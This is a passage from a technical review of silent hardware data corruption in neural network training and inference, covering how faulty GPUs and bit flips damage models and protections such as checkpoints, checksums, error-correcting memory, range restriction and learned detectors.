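All the incidents came from defective GPUs, and the errors recurred on the same devices, so radiation was apparently not the main cause. Lei and colleagues call these faults permanent, but "intermittent" describes them better. One faulty GPU produced a different loss in only one of 50 identical training runs. The researchers traced its errors to a matrix product and repeated that product 920,000 times. Instead of the correct result, −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large positive value, or infinity. The errors appeared only when the inputs lay within certain ranges.

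Many silent faults appear only after a GPU has passed its initial tests. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only 25% of the silent faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, report a higher detection rate of about 70% for diagnostic tools.

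A silent error can also cause a visible crash. In one case described by Zheng and colleagues, a GPU miscounted the tokens to send to each part of a model, and the program later stopped with a message about mismatched array sizes. An engineer could easily record such a crash as a software bug, so the causes listed in a log are partly guesses.

Logs also omit errors that nobody noticed. If a wrong value leaves the training loss looking normal, the job continues and the log has no entry. Most of the incidents that AEGIS found had not triggered the usual alarms for infinities and undefined numbers, so an ordinary log would probably have missed them. The true number of errors is the detected number divided by the share that detection catches, but that share can't be determined from the log.

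Other checks, such as periodically replaying part of the training, found only one more case, which Lei and colleagues take as a sign that AEGIS is effective. This is fairly weak evidence, because those checks can miss the same faults. One GPU went wrong in one run out of 50, so a single replay would miss it about 98% of the time.

### How one wrong value spreads in a training step

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the network processes a batch of examples and computes the loss. A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient. Let $\delta_l$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the sums $z_l$ in layer $l$. Then

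$$\delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\right)\odot\varphi'(z_l), \qquad \text{gradient for } W_l = \delta_l\, y_{l-1}^{\top}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A wrong activation $y_{l-1}$ does damage in two ways. It changes the later layers and the loss, and the backward pass uses it again to compute the gradient for $W_l$. A wrong $\delta_l$ leaves the current loss unchanged, but it corrupts the gradients of layer $l$ and of every layer before it.

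In the toy classifier, suppose the correct answer is "pedestrian" and the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The gradients for the two pedestrian weights should be −0.85 and −0.43. If a fault replaces the activation 2.0 with 0, they become 0 and −0.57. The first weight gets no correction, and the second gets too much, even though its own activation was correct.

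Large runs split each batch among $M$ copies of the model and average their gradients:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m$$

With 1,000 copies of the model, an error of 0.85 in one copy's gradient changes the average by only 0.00085, but an error of $10^{30}$ changes it by $10^{27}$, and a single undefined value makes the average undefined. Every copy then applies the same wrong update, so comparing the copies' weights does not reveal the error.

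The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can prolong the damage. The popular Adam method keeps two running averages for each weight. Leaving out small correction terms, it computes

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,\bar g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g^{\,2}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ are common settings. Suppose one weight's gradient is 1,000 times its usual size for a single step. Through $m$, the error moves the weight by about $32\eta$ over the next few dozen steps, whereas a normal step moves it by roughly $\eta$ at most. Meanwhile $v$ has become about 1,000 times too large and needs some 6,900 steps to recover. For much of that time the weight hardly learns, because its updates are at first about 32 times too small.

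Many training programs clip the gradient, shrinking all of it when its total length exceeds a limit such as 1, but a single wrong entry can still be far too large after clipping. In a model with 60 million weights and a gradient of length 1, a typical entry is about 1/7,700, so a wrong entry clipped to 1 is still about 7,700 times the typical size.

### Gradient errors on faulty machines

Most research on how hardware errors spread uses simulated errors, but Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. All the healthy machines gave identical results for the same calculation, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty machine.

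The researchers first compared the outputs of a Transformer's alternating attention and feed-forward blocks on faulty and healthy machines. After each comparison they overwrote the faulty machine's values with the healthy ones, so that errors could not accumulate. Three of the faulty machines produced no errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from attention blocks in the forward pass were wrong, and on the second worst 0.5%. On the other 13, fewer than one in 60,000 were wrong. The errors tended to come in bursts, with long error-free periods between them.

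In the next test, the researchers let errors build up during each training step, then copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one. They divided the length of the error in the gradient by the length of the correct gradient. The largest ratio in any step was 5.1% on the worst machine and below 2% on 12 of the 15 machines. All three machines that had made no errors in the first test made some in this one, though the effect on one was negligible.

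At the worst moment, one machine produced values in the backward pass that were wrong by an average factor of about $10^{13}$, yet its gradient error never exceeded 1.7%. Both results can be right if the correct values were close to zero, because a small absolute error is then a very large relative error.

The effect of a 5% gradient error depends on how the error is distributed across the weights, which the percentage doesn't show. The model in this test had roughly 8 billion weights. If the whole error fell on one of them, that weight's gradient would be wrong by about 4,500 times its typical size, enough to cause the problem with Adam described above. An error spread thinly over many weights would matter much less.

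### Forward and backward errors

Researchers can't choose where an error occurs on a faulty machine, so two studies from 2026 used fault injection. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained small versions of the LLaMA language model on one GPU. Just before a matrix-multiply instruction ran, they flipped a chosen bit in one of its inputs, and they restored the bit afterwards. In their tests of bit position and error location, they trained a 60-million-weight model for 1,000 steps and injected errors in one step out of ten.

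As in trained networks, the exponent bits mattered most. Flips in the top three exponent bits of BF16 numbers made the loss undefined, and flips in the next two raised the loss by more than the usual variation between clean runs. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had no noticeable effect.

Altenbernd and colleagues then confined the errors to one matrix product at a time. Flips in the forward pass sometimes caused a brief jump in the loss, but almost all lasting increases came from flips in the backward pass. Only errors in the backward pass raised the length of the gradient from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and $10^{19}$, and in some runs to infinity.

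*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the forward pass. For each token, an attention block computes a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query matches the key of each token that the current one can attend to, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the values using those shares. A corrupted value can make the output enormous, but a corrupted query or key can only change the shares, so the output looks normal even though the model is attending to the wrong tokens.

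The researchers injected errors into one layer of each of two models, with 135 million and 124 million weights. In 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. They recorded the largest increase in loss during training and the increase that remained at the end. Errors in queries and keys barely raised the loss when they happened but left some of the largest differences at the end. Errors in the values and in the feed-forward block raised the loss sharply, but later training mostly reversed the increase. The same pattern appeared in the 135-million-weight model when they injected errors ten times less often or in a different layer. The location of errors mattered much less in the backward pass.

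"Lasting" damage can still be small. Clean runs of the two models ended with losses within 0.0005 of each other, so an increase of 0.001 would already stand out. The study supports ranking forward errors by their final effect, but it doesn't show that every query or key error noticeably harms a model.

Both studies also simplify the hardware. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors only into matrix multiplication. They point out that checksums on matrix products mostly failed to catch errors when Ma and colleagues tried them on the real machines, which suggests that many of the faults were elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues found that a GPU's units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than its matrix units.

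### Weight drift while the loss looks normal

In their longest test, Ma and colleagues let errors accumulate over many training steps. The loss on the faulty machines stayed close to the loss on the healthy ones, but the weights moved further and further from those on the healthy machines.

This is possible because very different weights can compute the same thing, as in the earlier case of two rescaled layers. A large network also has many directions in which the weights can move with little increase in loss. A small difference between the two models can also grow without further faults, because their slightly different weights produce slightly different gradients, which push the weights further apart. Changing the order of the training data has a similar effect, and nobody considers the resulting model damaged.

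Weight drift by itself is poor evidence of harm. In the injection tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, errors in every matrix product moved the weights away from those of the clean run. Runs with a higher loss had drifted relatively far, but so had some runs without one.

A better test is performance on text that the model has not seen. Xia and colleagues trained two models, with about 1 billion and 0.6 billion weights, from random starting weights. They injected errors into ten numbers at a time, 813 times in 814 steps. Perplexity, a score based on the average loss in which lower is better, rose by 4.0 in the larger model and by 5.4 in the smaller one. The loss figures imply that the models trained without errors had a perplexity of around 230, which is high because they had seen only about 100 million tokens of text. The errors therefore raised perplexity by only about 2%.

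Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, gave more worrying results. On most of the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues tested, fine-tuned models performed about as well as those from the healthy machine. On some, the loss spiked, and in a few cases the errors ruined the weights completely. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the impact of silent errors correlated strongly with training stability, so a faulty GPU that is harmless in one run may ruin another.

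Silent errors can clearly damage a model when they are frequent or very large. None of these experiments shows that drift alone, at the error rates in production records, has made a finished model worse, but they can't rule it out, because an average loss can hide a specific weakness. If one in 1,000 tokens involves a rare skill and the loss on those tokens rises by 1, the average rises by only 0.001. That is smaller than the variation of about 0.006 between clean runs of the 60-million-weight model with different random starting weights.

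### Recomputing a step

The repair that takes the least computation is to discard a suspicious gradient and recompute it from the same weights and batch. If the fault is transient, or intermittent and rare, the second attempt will probably be correct. This works only if the program can recognise a bad step and still has the weights and the optimizer's running averages from before the bad update.

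Altenbernd and colleagues look for sudden changes in the size of the gradient and of the weight updates. When their detector raises an alarm, the program recomputes the latest step. They report that this effectively limited the damage in models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights.

Xia and colleagues propose a method called TrainSDC, which computes all queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. It also checks whether the signal grows unusually at a few layers on one GPU compared with the others. If either check raises an alarm, the program repeats the step before updating the weights.

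The third part protects the backward pass by multiplying the loss, and therefore every gradient, by $2^{15}$, then dividing the gradients by the same number before the update. A gradient of $2^{-20}$ has the stored exponent 107, or 01101011 in binary. After scaling, the exponent is 122, or 01111010. Scaling changes the bit worth 16 from 0 to 1, so flipping that bit now makes the number 65,536 times smaller instead of 65,536 times larger. The top bit is still 0 after scaling, so a flip there remains just as dangerous.

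Xia and colleagues compared these parts in the two larger models. The table shows how much worse the perplexity was than in a clean run, with ten or 100,000 wrong numbers in each injection:

| Protection | Llama 3.2-1B, 10 | Qwen3-0.6B, 10 | Llama 3.2-1B, 100,000 | Qwen3-0.6B, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 5.43 | training failed | training failed |
| Detector of Altenbernd and colleagues | 2.49 | 3.24 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
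| Query and key check only | 4.00 | 5.22 | 21.7 | 28.5 |
| Gradient scaling only | 0.07 | 0.25 | training failed | training failed |
| All of TrainSDC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Queries and keys were the most vulnerable part of the forward pass, but protecting them alone barely helped against small errors. Gradient scaling removed most of the damage from these errors, which agrees with what Altenbernd and colleagues found, that errors in the backward pass matter most. Their detector worked better when 100,000 numbers were wrong than when ten were, probably because larger disturbances are easier to detect.

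The alarms also missed many forward errors. With ten wrong numbers per injection, they caught 43% of these errors in the Llama model and 41% in the Qwen model. With 100,000 wrong numbers, they caught 86% and 78%. Every error in the queries and keys themselves set off an alarm. False alarms were rare, at one in 1,628 clean steps.

TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% for the Llama model and 6.76% for the Qwen model. It should not reduce clean accuracy, because multiplying and dividing by a power of two leaves the update unchanged as long as the numbers stay within range, and a repeated step computes what the first attempt should have computed. But recovery was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the repeated step always ran without a fault. The defective GPUs at ByteDance could corrupt the second attempt as well, and if a GPU makes the same mistake both times, comparing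 the two results won't reveal it.

### Restoring a checkpoint

When a job crashes, or someone notices an error too late to repeat the step, training restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the training data. Restoring only the weights would not be enough, because a corrupted running average could disturb them again.

Saving more often costs time, but it reduces the work lost in a crash. If saving takes $C$ seconds, happens every $T$ seconds, and crashes come every $M$ seconds on average, the share of time lost is roughly

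$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

because an average crash destroys half an interval of work. The loss is smallest at $T = \sqrt{2CM}$. With a crash every 3.1 hours, as in the Llama 3 run, and saves that take ten seconds, the best interval is about eight minutes and the loss is 4.2%, not counting the time to restart.

This calculation assumes that the latest checkpoint is good. After a silent error, the program may save corrupted weights several times before anyone notices. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defective GPU causes a visible error in 1% of steps, the error takes about 100 steps to appear and spoils about one checkpoint. At 0.01%, it takes about 10,000 steps and spoils ten or more checkpoints. Operators must then return to a checkpoint from before the corruption, if they kept one, and repeat the training since then.

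Restoring a checkpoint also helps to find the cause. Lockwood's *Silent data corruption* describes the usual approach as going back, recomputing and seeing whether the strange behaviour returns. The results can differ between runs. ByteDance engineers ran one job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and spiked again in at least four of the remaining six, at different steps. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed a defective GPU.

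Zheng and colleagues estimate that using repetition alone to find a GPU that causes visible errors in 0.01% of steps would take 2.9 times as much computing power as the full training run. Their system, SDCHunter, divides the cluster into two halves that process identical data and compares fingerprints of the results. This requires exactly repeatable calculations, but making them repeatable had no measurable effect on training speed at ByteDance.

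Once SDCHunter has found the group of machines whose results differ, operators remove that group and resume training within an hour. They identify the defective GPU later, while the job runs on healthy machines. ByteDance has handled 40 incidents this way. Removing the hardware matters as much as restoring the weights, because a defective GPU left in the cluster can corrupt them again.

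## Hardware and software protection added around a network

Engineers can protect a trained network by adding checks, copies or repairs around it while leaving its weights essentially unchanged. This is useful in a car or a satellite, which has to keep running on the chip it has and often must answer within milliseconds, whereas a data centre can remove a defective GPU and repeat the lost work. Most of these additions do nothing until a check fails, so they should not affect accuracy when there are no faults, but they require extra hardware, memory or time. The main danger to accuracy is a false alarm, which can trigger an unnecessary repair that spoils a correct answer.

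### Copies and voting

The oldest protection is to run the same calculation more than once. Two copies can reveal an error by disagreeing, but they can't show which copy is wrong. With three copies, the system takes the majority answer. If each copy independently gives a wrong answer with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{wrong majority}) \le 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 1\%$ this is about 0.03%. Clean accuracy doesn't change, since three fault-free copies agree. *MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020) adds that the two copies in the majority can repair the third by overwriting its weights.

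The formula holds only if the copies fail independently. If all three read their weights from the same memory, one flipped bit gives all three the same wrong weight. In the toy classifier, flipping the sign of the shared weight 0.3 would make all three copies vote "empty road". Running the network three times on one chip catches most transient faults in the arithmetic, but a permanently broken multiplier can cause the same mistake every time. A fault in the circuit that counts the votes can also make the final output wrong.

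Full triplication adds about 200% to the hardware or the running time, so designers look for parts they can leave unprotected. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) reviews designs that triplicate only the layers in which errors most often change the answer. If those layers take 20% of the computation, the overhead falls from 200% to 40%. The designer has to find these layers by fault injection, then repeat the injection to confirm that protecting them improved the network. Some designs reduce the overhead further by using simplified copies, which correct fewer errors.

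Control logic is another candidate for protection, because a fault there can corrupt a whole block of outputs. *Software–Hardware Co-Designed Fault-Tolerance and Optimization for a Spaceborne CNN FPGA Accelerator* describes a satellite design that triplicates its controllers and state machines but not its arithmetic. It uses two differently built branches of the network and an estimate of the confidence in each result to protect against arithmetic errors. In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) describe a satellite accelerator that can switch its redundancy on and off, so only critical tasks incur the full overhead.

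### Error-correcting memory

A Hamming code protects memory with far less extra storage than copying it would need. It adds check bits, each set so that a chosen group of positions contains an even number of ones. In the smallest useful version, a word has seven positions, with check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4. The check bit at position 2, for example, covers every position whose binary number has a 1 in the twos place, which are positions 2, 3, 6 and 7. If bit 6 flips, the checks at positions 2 and 4 fail and the check at position 1 passes. The positions of the failed checks add up to 6, so the hardware flips bit 6 back.

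Server memory commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, an overhead of 12.5%. The check bits let the hardware correct one wrong bit or detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error, in which case the hardware may flip a fourth bit that was correct, leaving four wrong.

The code works well when errors are rare. In an 8-bit ResNet-50, a bit error rate of $10^{-5}$ gives about 2,000 wrong bits in some 3.25 million words, but on average fewer than one word has two errors. At the 1% rate of low-voltage memory, the result is very different. The probability that a 64-bit word has at least two errors is

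$$1 - 0.99^{64} - 64 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{63} \approx 1 - 0.5256 - 0.3398 = 0.1346$$

This is the 13.5% that Stutz and colleagues cite as an argument against such codes. The true figure is 16.2%, because errors can occur in all 72 bits, including the eight check bits. That leaves about half a million words of the ResNet-50 uncorrected. Stronger codes need more check bits for each additional error they correct.

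Error correction can also fail when errors arrive close together in space or time and land in the same memory word. Designers can place neighbouring cells in different words, so that one particle strike puts at most one error in each. They can also read and rewrite the memory regularly to correct errors before a second one reaches the same word. Neither measure protects against arithmetic errors or scheduler faults.

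Some designs avoid the 12.5% memory overhead by storing the check bits inside the weights. Ponader and colleagues describe one that takes a bit from each of eight 8-bit weights to protect the group. Cano-Páez and colleagues object that if the network doesn't need those bits, the designer could have removed them and saved the memory. They list one such design, Stegano-ECC, which kept a ResNet-50 at its fault-free accuracy of 75% up to a bit error rate of $10^{-6}$ but lost 45 percentage points at $10^{-4}$. Another design uses a single parity bit to detect a wrong weight, then replaces the weight with a harmless value. A small image classifier protected this way kept its fault-free accuracy of 89.9% at a bit error rate of $10^{-4}$.

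### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Codes in memory can't show whether a multiplier worked, but the arithmetic of matrices allows a cheap test. The method, known as algorithm-based fault tolerance, dates from 1984. Take two inputs, the rows of $X$, and two neurons, the columns of $W$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

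Adding the rows of $X$ gives (4, 6). Multiplying this by $W$ gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of the output $Y$, and 19 + 43 and 22 + 50 are indeed 62 and 72. Similarly, adding the columns of $W$ gives 11 and 15, and multiplying $X$ by these gives 41 and 93, the row sums of $Y$. Writing $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, the two checks are

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}(XW) = (\mathbf{1}^{\top}X)\,W, \qquad (XW)\,\mathbf{1} = X\,(W\mathbf{1})$$

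Suppose a fault flips the bit worth 8 in the entry 22, changing it to 30. The second column then adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the first row to 49 instead of 41. The wrong entry must be where that row and column cross, and subtracting the difference of 8 restores 22.

This repair also works if all the wrong entries are in one column, because each row then has only one error. A rectangular block of errors usually leaves too little information for the repair. Given the mix of error patterns in Rech's beam tests on a GPU, checksums over the whole output could repair roughly half of the errors in convolutions and would detect most of the rest without repairing them.

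The errors a checksum catches also depend on when the system computes it. If the weight 6 changes to 7 before the multiplication starts, the output becomes 19, 23, 43 and 53. The column check still passes because both sides use the wrong weight and give (62, 76). The row check fails if the system stored the sums 11 and 15 while the weights were correct, because the output rows now add up to 42 and 96. Cano-Páez and colleagues point out that checksums designed only to protect the operation do not protect the stored parameters.

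For a product with $m$ inputs and $p$ neurons, the column check adds one multiplication for every $m$ multiplications in the original product, and the row check with stored sums adds one for every $p$. With 1,024 neurons, the row check increases the number of multiplications by only about 0.1%. But neither check covers calculations outside the matrix products, such as activation functions, and checksums missed most errors on the faulty training machines described earlier.

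### Rounding thresholds and 8-bit checksums

In floating-point arithmetic the two sides of a check rarely agree exactly, because the hardware rounds after each addition and the two sides add in different orders. The system therefore raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds a threshold. A safe threshold follows from a standard bound on the rounding error of a sum of $n$ terms, which is roughly

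$$n\,u \sum_i |x_i|$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding, $2^{-24}$ for FP32. For 1,024 terms between −1 and 1 the bound can reach 0.06, although the actual rounding error is usually thousands of times smaller. A threshold at the bound never gives a false alarm but lets small hardware errors through. A much lower one catches more of them but will sometimes stop a healthy run.

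The threshold is easier to choose for a neural network, because small errors seldom change its answer. For example, the toy classifier has a margin of 0.15 per score, so an alarm for a difference of 0.001 would be pointless. *ApproxABFT* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an approximate form of the checksum method for neural networks. A loose threshold is riskier for early layers, because a later layer might amplify the error.

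Integer sums have no rounding, so the threshold can be zero, but the checksums don't fit the hardware. A sum of sixteen 8-bit numbers can be as low as −2,048, while the inputs of an 8-bit multiplier stop at −128. *TR-ABFT* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a method for satellite accelerators, offers two solutions. One splits each checksum into smaller pieces. The other keeps only the remainder after division by 239, which fits into a signed 8-bit number if it runs from −119 to 119. The check still works because sums and products of remainders follow the same rules as ordinary ones.

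With 239 as the divisor, the check detects any single flipped bit, because the flip changes the sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 239. With 255, two flips eight positions apart could cancel. If one adds 256 and the other subtracts 1, the sum changes by 255 and the remainder stays the same. With 239, the check also detects any two flips in a 32-bit sum. It would miss about one in 239 larger random errors.

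Hua and colleagues compute checksums for each tile of a matrix and run the checks on the accelerator's own multipliers, without changing the chip. On a 16-by-16 array, this added between 6.37% and 24.61% to the computation for ResNet and two object detectors. The lowest figure is close to the 1/16 added by one extra row for every 16. The method detects errors but doesn't correct them, so the system has to recompute the affected tile. It targets transient errors from radiation, and a permanently broken multiplier would probably corrupt the recomputed tile too.

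Checksums can also be optional. Cora, Vacca and colleagues describe RePAIR, a platform for aircraft and spacecraft that combines a small processor with a TPU-like array. Its plain mode has no overhead, while its testing mode checks every matrix product with a fixed overhead of three clock cycles. The platform can also run a self-test for permanent defects in the array.

### Range restriction

The most damaging bit flips turn ordinary numbers into enormous ones, and a simple comparison can catch those. Before deployment, engineers run the network on many ordinary inputs and record the lowest and highest activation at various points, $T_{\text{low}}$ and $T_{\text{up}}$. In use, extra layers compare every activation with these bounds. They can either clip an activation outside the bounds to the nearest one or replace it with zero:

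$$r_{\text{clip}}(x) = \min(\max(x, T_{\text{low}}), T_{\text{up}}), \qquad r_{\text{zero}}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } T_{\text{low}} \le x \le T_{\text{up}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) tested this on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, using bounds taken from 143,000 training photographs. The upper bounds in ResNet-50 were between 1 and 45, depending on the layer, far below the $10^{38}$ that an exponent flip can produce.

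The researchers first measured how well the bounds detect errors. A single random bit flip in an FP32 weight changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.8% of cases for ResNet-50, 2.4% for VGG-16 and 2.2% for AlexNet. At least one activation exceeded its bound in about 99% or more of these errors. Almost all of them came from flips in the top exponent bit, which explains why a simple bounds check detects them.

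The repair tests used only flips in sign and exponent bits, with up to ten per image. In the unprotected networks, ten weight flips made at least 50% of the correct answers wrong, and ten activation flips made at least 32% wrong. Zeroing reduced these shares to about 1% or less for weight flips and below 0.5% for activation flips, at least a 38-fold reduction. Clipping to the bound was much less effective against weight flips, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet, because it leaves a wrong activation as large as the network ever produces. A variant called Backflip, which estimates the original value from the size of the wrong one, did about as well as zeroing.

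Infinities and undefined values were harder to remove. With ten weight flips, they still appeared in 22% of runs with VGG-16 and 26% with AlexNet. But they are easy to notice, and Geissler and colleagues assume that the system can then repeat the run or switch to a backup.

They also retrained ResNet-50 on images from traffic cameras and counted dangerous mistakes separately, such as classifying a pedestrian as background. A common dangerous mistake after weight flips was classifying a pedestrian as a car. Zeroing or Backflip prevented more than 99% of these. The protection reduced dangerous and harmless mistakes by roughly the same proportion.

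All these results are for FP32, but they should also hold for BF16, which has the same number of exponent bits. An 8-bit integer format already limits the range of every stored activation, so the method helps less there. In any format, it misses wrong values that stay within the bounds.

### Unusual inputs outside the recorded range

Clean accuracy was the same with and without the bounds, because no activation exceeded its bound on any fault-free test image. This is limited evidence that the bounds would leave accuracy unchanged on unusual inputs. A test image from the same source as 143,000 earlier ones has only about a one in 143,000 chance of setting a new maximum at a given layer, so few or none of the 1,000 images in the photographic test set would be expected to exceed a bound. An overexposed image or an uncommon object may excite some neuron more strongly than anything in the training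 data did.

Suppose the toy classifier's first activation never exceeded 3 in training, and a pedestrian in a bright reflective jacket raises it to 3.5 while the second stays at 1. Clipping the first activation to 3 gives scores of 1.8 for "pedestrian" and 1.2 for "empty road", so the network correctly detects the pedestrian. Setting it to zero instead gives 0.3 and 0.6, so the network misses the pedestrian because zeroing removed the unusually strong evidence for one.

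Suppose instead that the road is empty, the correct activations are 0.2 and 1, and a hardware fault turns the first into $10^{38}$. Clipping again gives 1.8 and 1.2, which is now a false "pedestrian", while zeroing gives the right answer. Zeroing therefore works better than clipping for hardware errors but worse for unfamiliar scenes, and comparing an activation with the bound doesn't show which of the two caused it to be too large.

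Two measures should reduce the conflict. One is to set the zeroing limit at several times the recorded maximum. An unusual image would rarely exceed that limit, but most flips of the top exponent bit would still exceed it by dozens of orders of magnitude. The other is to reload the weights and rerun the input whenever a value is out of range. An error from a bit flip will usually disappear, while a real feature of the image will produce the same activation, which can then pass unchanged. Geissler and colleagues did not test either measure.

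### Learned error detectors

A fixed bound checks one activation at a time, but an error can also show in how values relate to each other. Cano-Páez and colleagues illustrate this with a digit classifier that mistook a 5 for a 7 after a bit flip. The score for "6", normally the lowest when the digit is a 7, was among the highest. Their detector, ESupNNet, is a small second network that takes the first network's scores as input and classifies whether they look damaged. They trained it on scores from healthy networks and from copies with one flipped bit in a 16-bit weight or bias.

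Across five image classifiers, the detector added between 0.32% and 1.13% to the number of parameters. It caught 91% to 95% of the wrong answers that bit flips caused, and gave a false alarm for 2.6% to 12% of the correct ones. Half of the cases in these tests were errors, but errors are far rarer in use. If a bit flip causes one wrong answer in a million, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% means about 26,000 false alarms for each wrong answer. This may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a reload and a second run, but it would be intolerable if every alarm stopped the vehicle.

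With no bit errors present, adding the detector lowered the paper's reported accuracy from 93.2% to 87.2% for MobileNetV3 and raised it from 80.9% to 81.6% for ResNet-50. Since the detector cannot change the predicted class, the paper presumably counts a false alarm as a mistake and a justified alarm as a success. This would explain why the figure for ResNet-50 was 18 points higher at a bit error rate of $10^{-6}$ than without errors, even though errors can only have made the network itself worse. A badly damaged network with a good detector can therefore score well on this measure while producing almost no usable answers.

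Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, build a detector into the accelerator, mainly to defend against attackers who choose which bits to flip. Counters in the chip record statistics of each layer's activations, such as the share of zeros and the frequency of extreme values, and a small classifier compares them with records from a fault-free run. The detector caught up to 98% of attacks on image networks and between 74% and 95% on language models. The estimated overhead is less than 3% in energy, less than 4% in chip area and about 10% in running time.

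These accuracy and overhead figures belong to different versions of the detector. Rahaman and colleagues measured accuracy on a software combination of three machine-learning models, but calculated overhead for a much smaller three-layer network meant to imitate it. The chip version may therefore be less accurate than the software version.

After an alarm, BARE-AI finds the layers whose statistics have shifted most and looks for unusual weights in them. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of a layer's healthy weights, it resets to $\mu$ every weight with

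$$\left|\frac{w - \mu}{\sigma}\right| > \tau$$

This restored image networks almost to their clean accuracy but only partly restored language models. The filter cannot find a corrupted weight of ordinary size, and it also resets healthy weights that are large. If the weights followed a normal distribution and $\tau$ were 3, it would reset 0.27% of the healthy weights in each suspect layer. A false alarm could therefore lower clean accuracy until the system reloads the weights.

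### Recovering the weights

MILR, the 2020 method of Ponader and colleagues, recovers lost weights by algebra. In the checksum example, suppose $W$ is lost but $X$ and the correct $Y$ are in safe storage. Then

$$W = X^{-1}Y = \begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\1.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The method uses pseudo-random numbers as the inputs $X$, so it can store a short seed instead of the numbers. From time to time it runs these inputs through each layer and compares the results with stored ones. If they differ, it solves for the layer's weights. It can recompute an entire layer, however many weights are wrong, if the neighbouring layers it relies on are intact. Many convolution layers would need too many stored outputs for this, so the method can recover only a limited number of wrong weights in them.

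MILR was designed mainly for encrypted memory, where one uncorrected bit flip scrambles a whole block of data on decryption, but it also helped with ordinary bit flips. In a small classifier of everyday images with 698,000 FP32 weights, a bit error rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ left about 130 weights with two or more errors, which the usual error-correcting code can't repair. Accuracy was 16.9% of its clean level with the code alone, 80.2% with MILR alone, and 100% with both.

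However, the stored data took up 54%, 89% and 102% as much space as the weights themselves in the three networks tested. A backup copy takes up as much space as the weights and restores them exactly, without the rounding errors of solving equations. A fingerprint of a few bytes per layer would detect errors, which addresses Ponader and colleagues' objection that a copy cannot do so. For most systems with reliable storage, a copy and a fingerprint look like the simpler choice. With either method, the network can give wrong answers between checks.

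### Faults covered, overhead and clean accuracy

The overheads in the table refer to different resources, so a lower percentage does not always mean a cheaper method.

| Method | Faults and errors covered | Main gaps | Overhead | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, compared | Errors in one copy (detected only) | Errors common to both copies | About 100% more computation | Unchanged |
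| Three copies with a vote | Errors in one copy | Errors common to all copies, faults in the voter | About 200% more computation | Unchanged |
| Triplicated control logic | Faults in controllers | Errors in weights and arithmetic | 200% of the control logic only | Unchanged |
| Error-correcting memory | One wrong bit per word | Two or more per word, arithmetic, control | 12.5% more memory | Unchanged |
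| Tile checksums (Hua and colleagues) | Errors in 8-bit matrix products (detected only) | Activation functions, some multiple errors | 6.4% to 24.6% more computation | Unchanged |
| Range restriction (Geissler and colleagues) | Flips that produce very large values | Wrong values within the bounds | A few simple operations per activation | Unchanged in tests, at risk on unusual inputs |
| ESupNNet | 91% to 95% of wrong answers from one parameter flip (detected only) | Subtle errors, rare-fault settings with many false alarms | 0.3% to 1.1% more parameters | Predictions unchanged, false alarms on 2.6% to 12% of correct answers |
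| BARE-AI | Weight flips, including chosen ones | Wrong weights of ordinary size are not repaired | Under 3% energy, under 4% area, about 10% time | Unchanged unless a false alarm triggers a repair |
| MILR | Many wrong weights in one layer | Wrong activations, several damaged layers together | 54% to 102% of the weights' storage | Nearly unchanged, apart from rounding after a repair |

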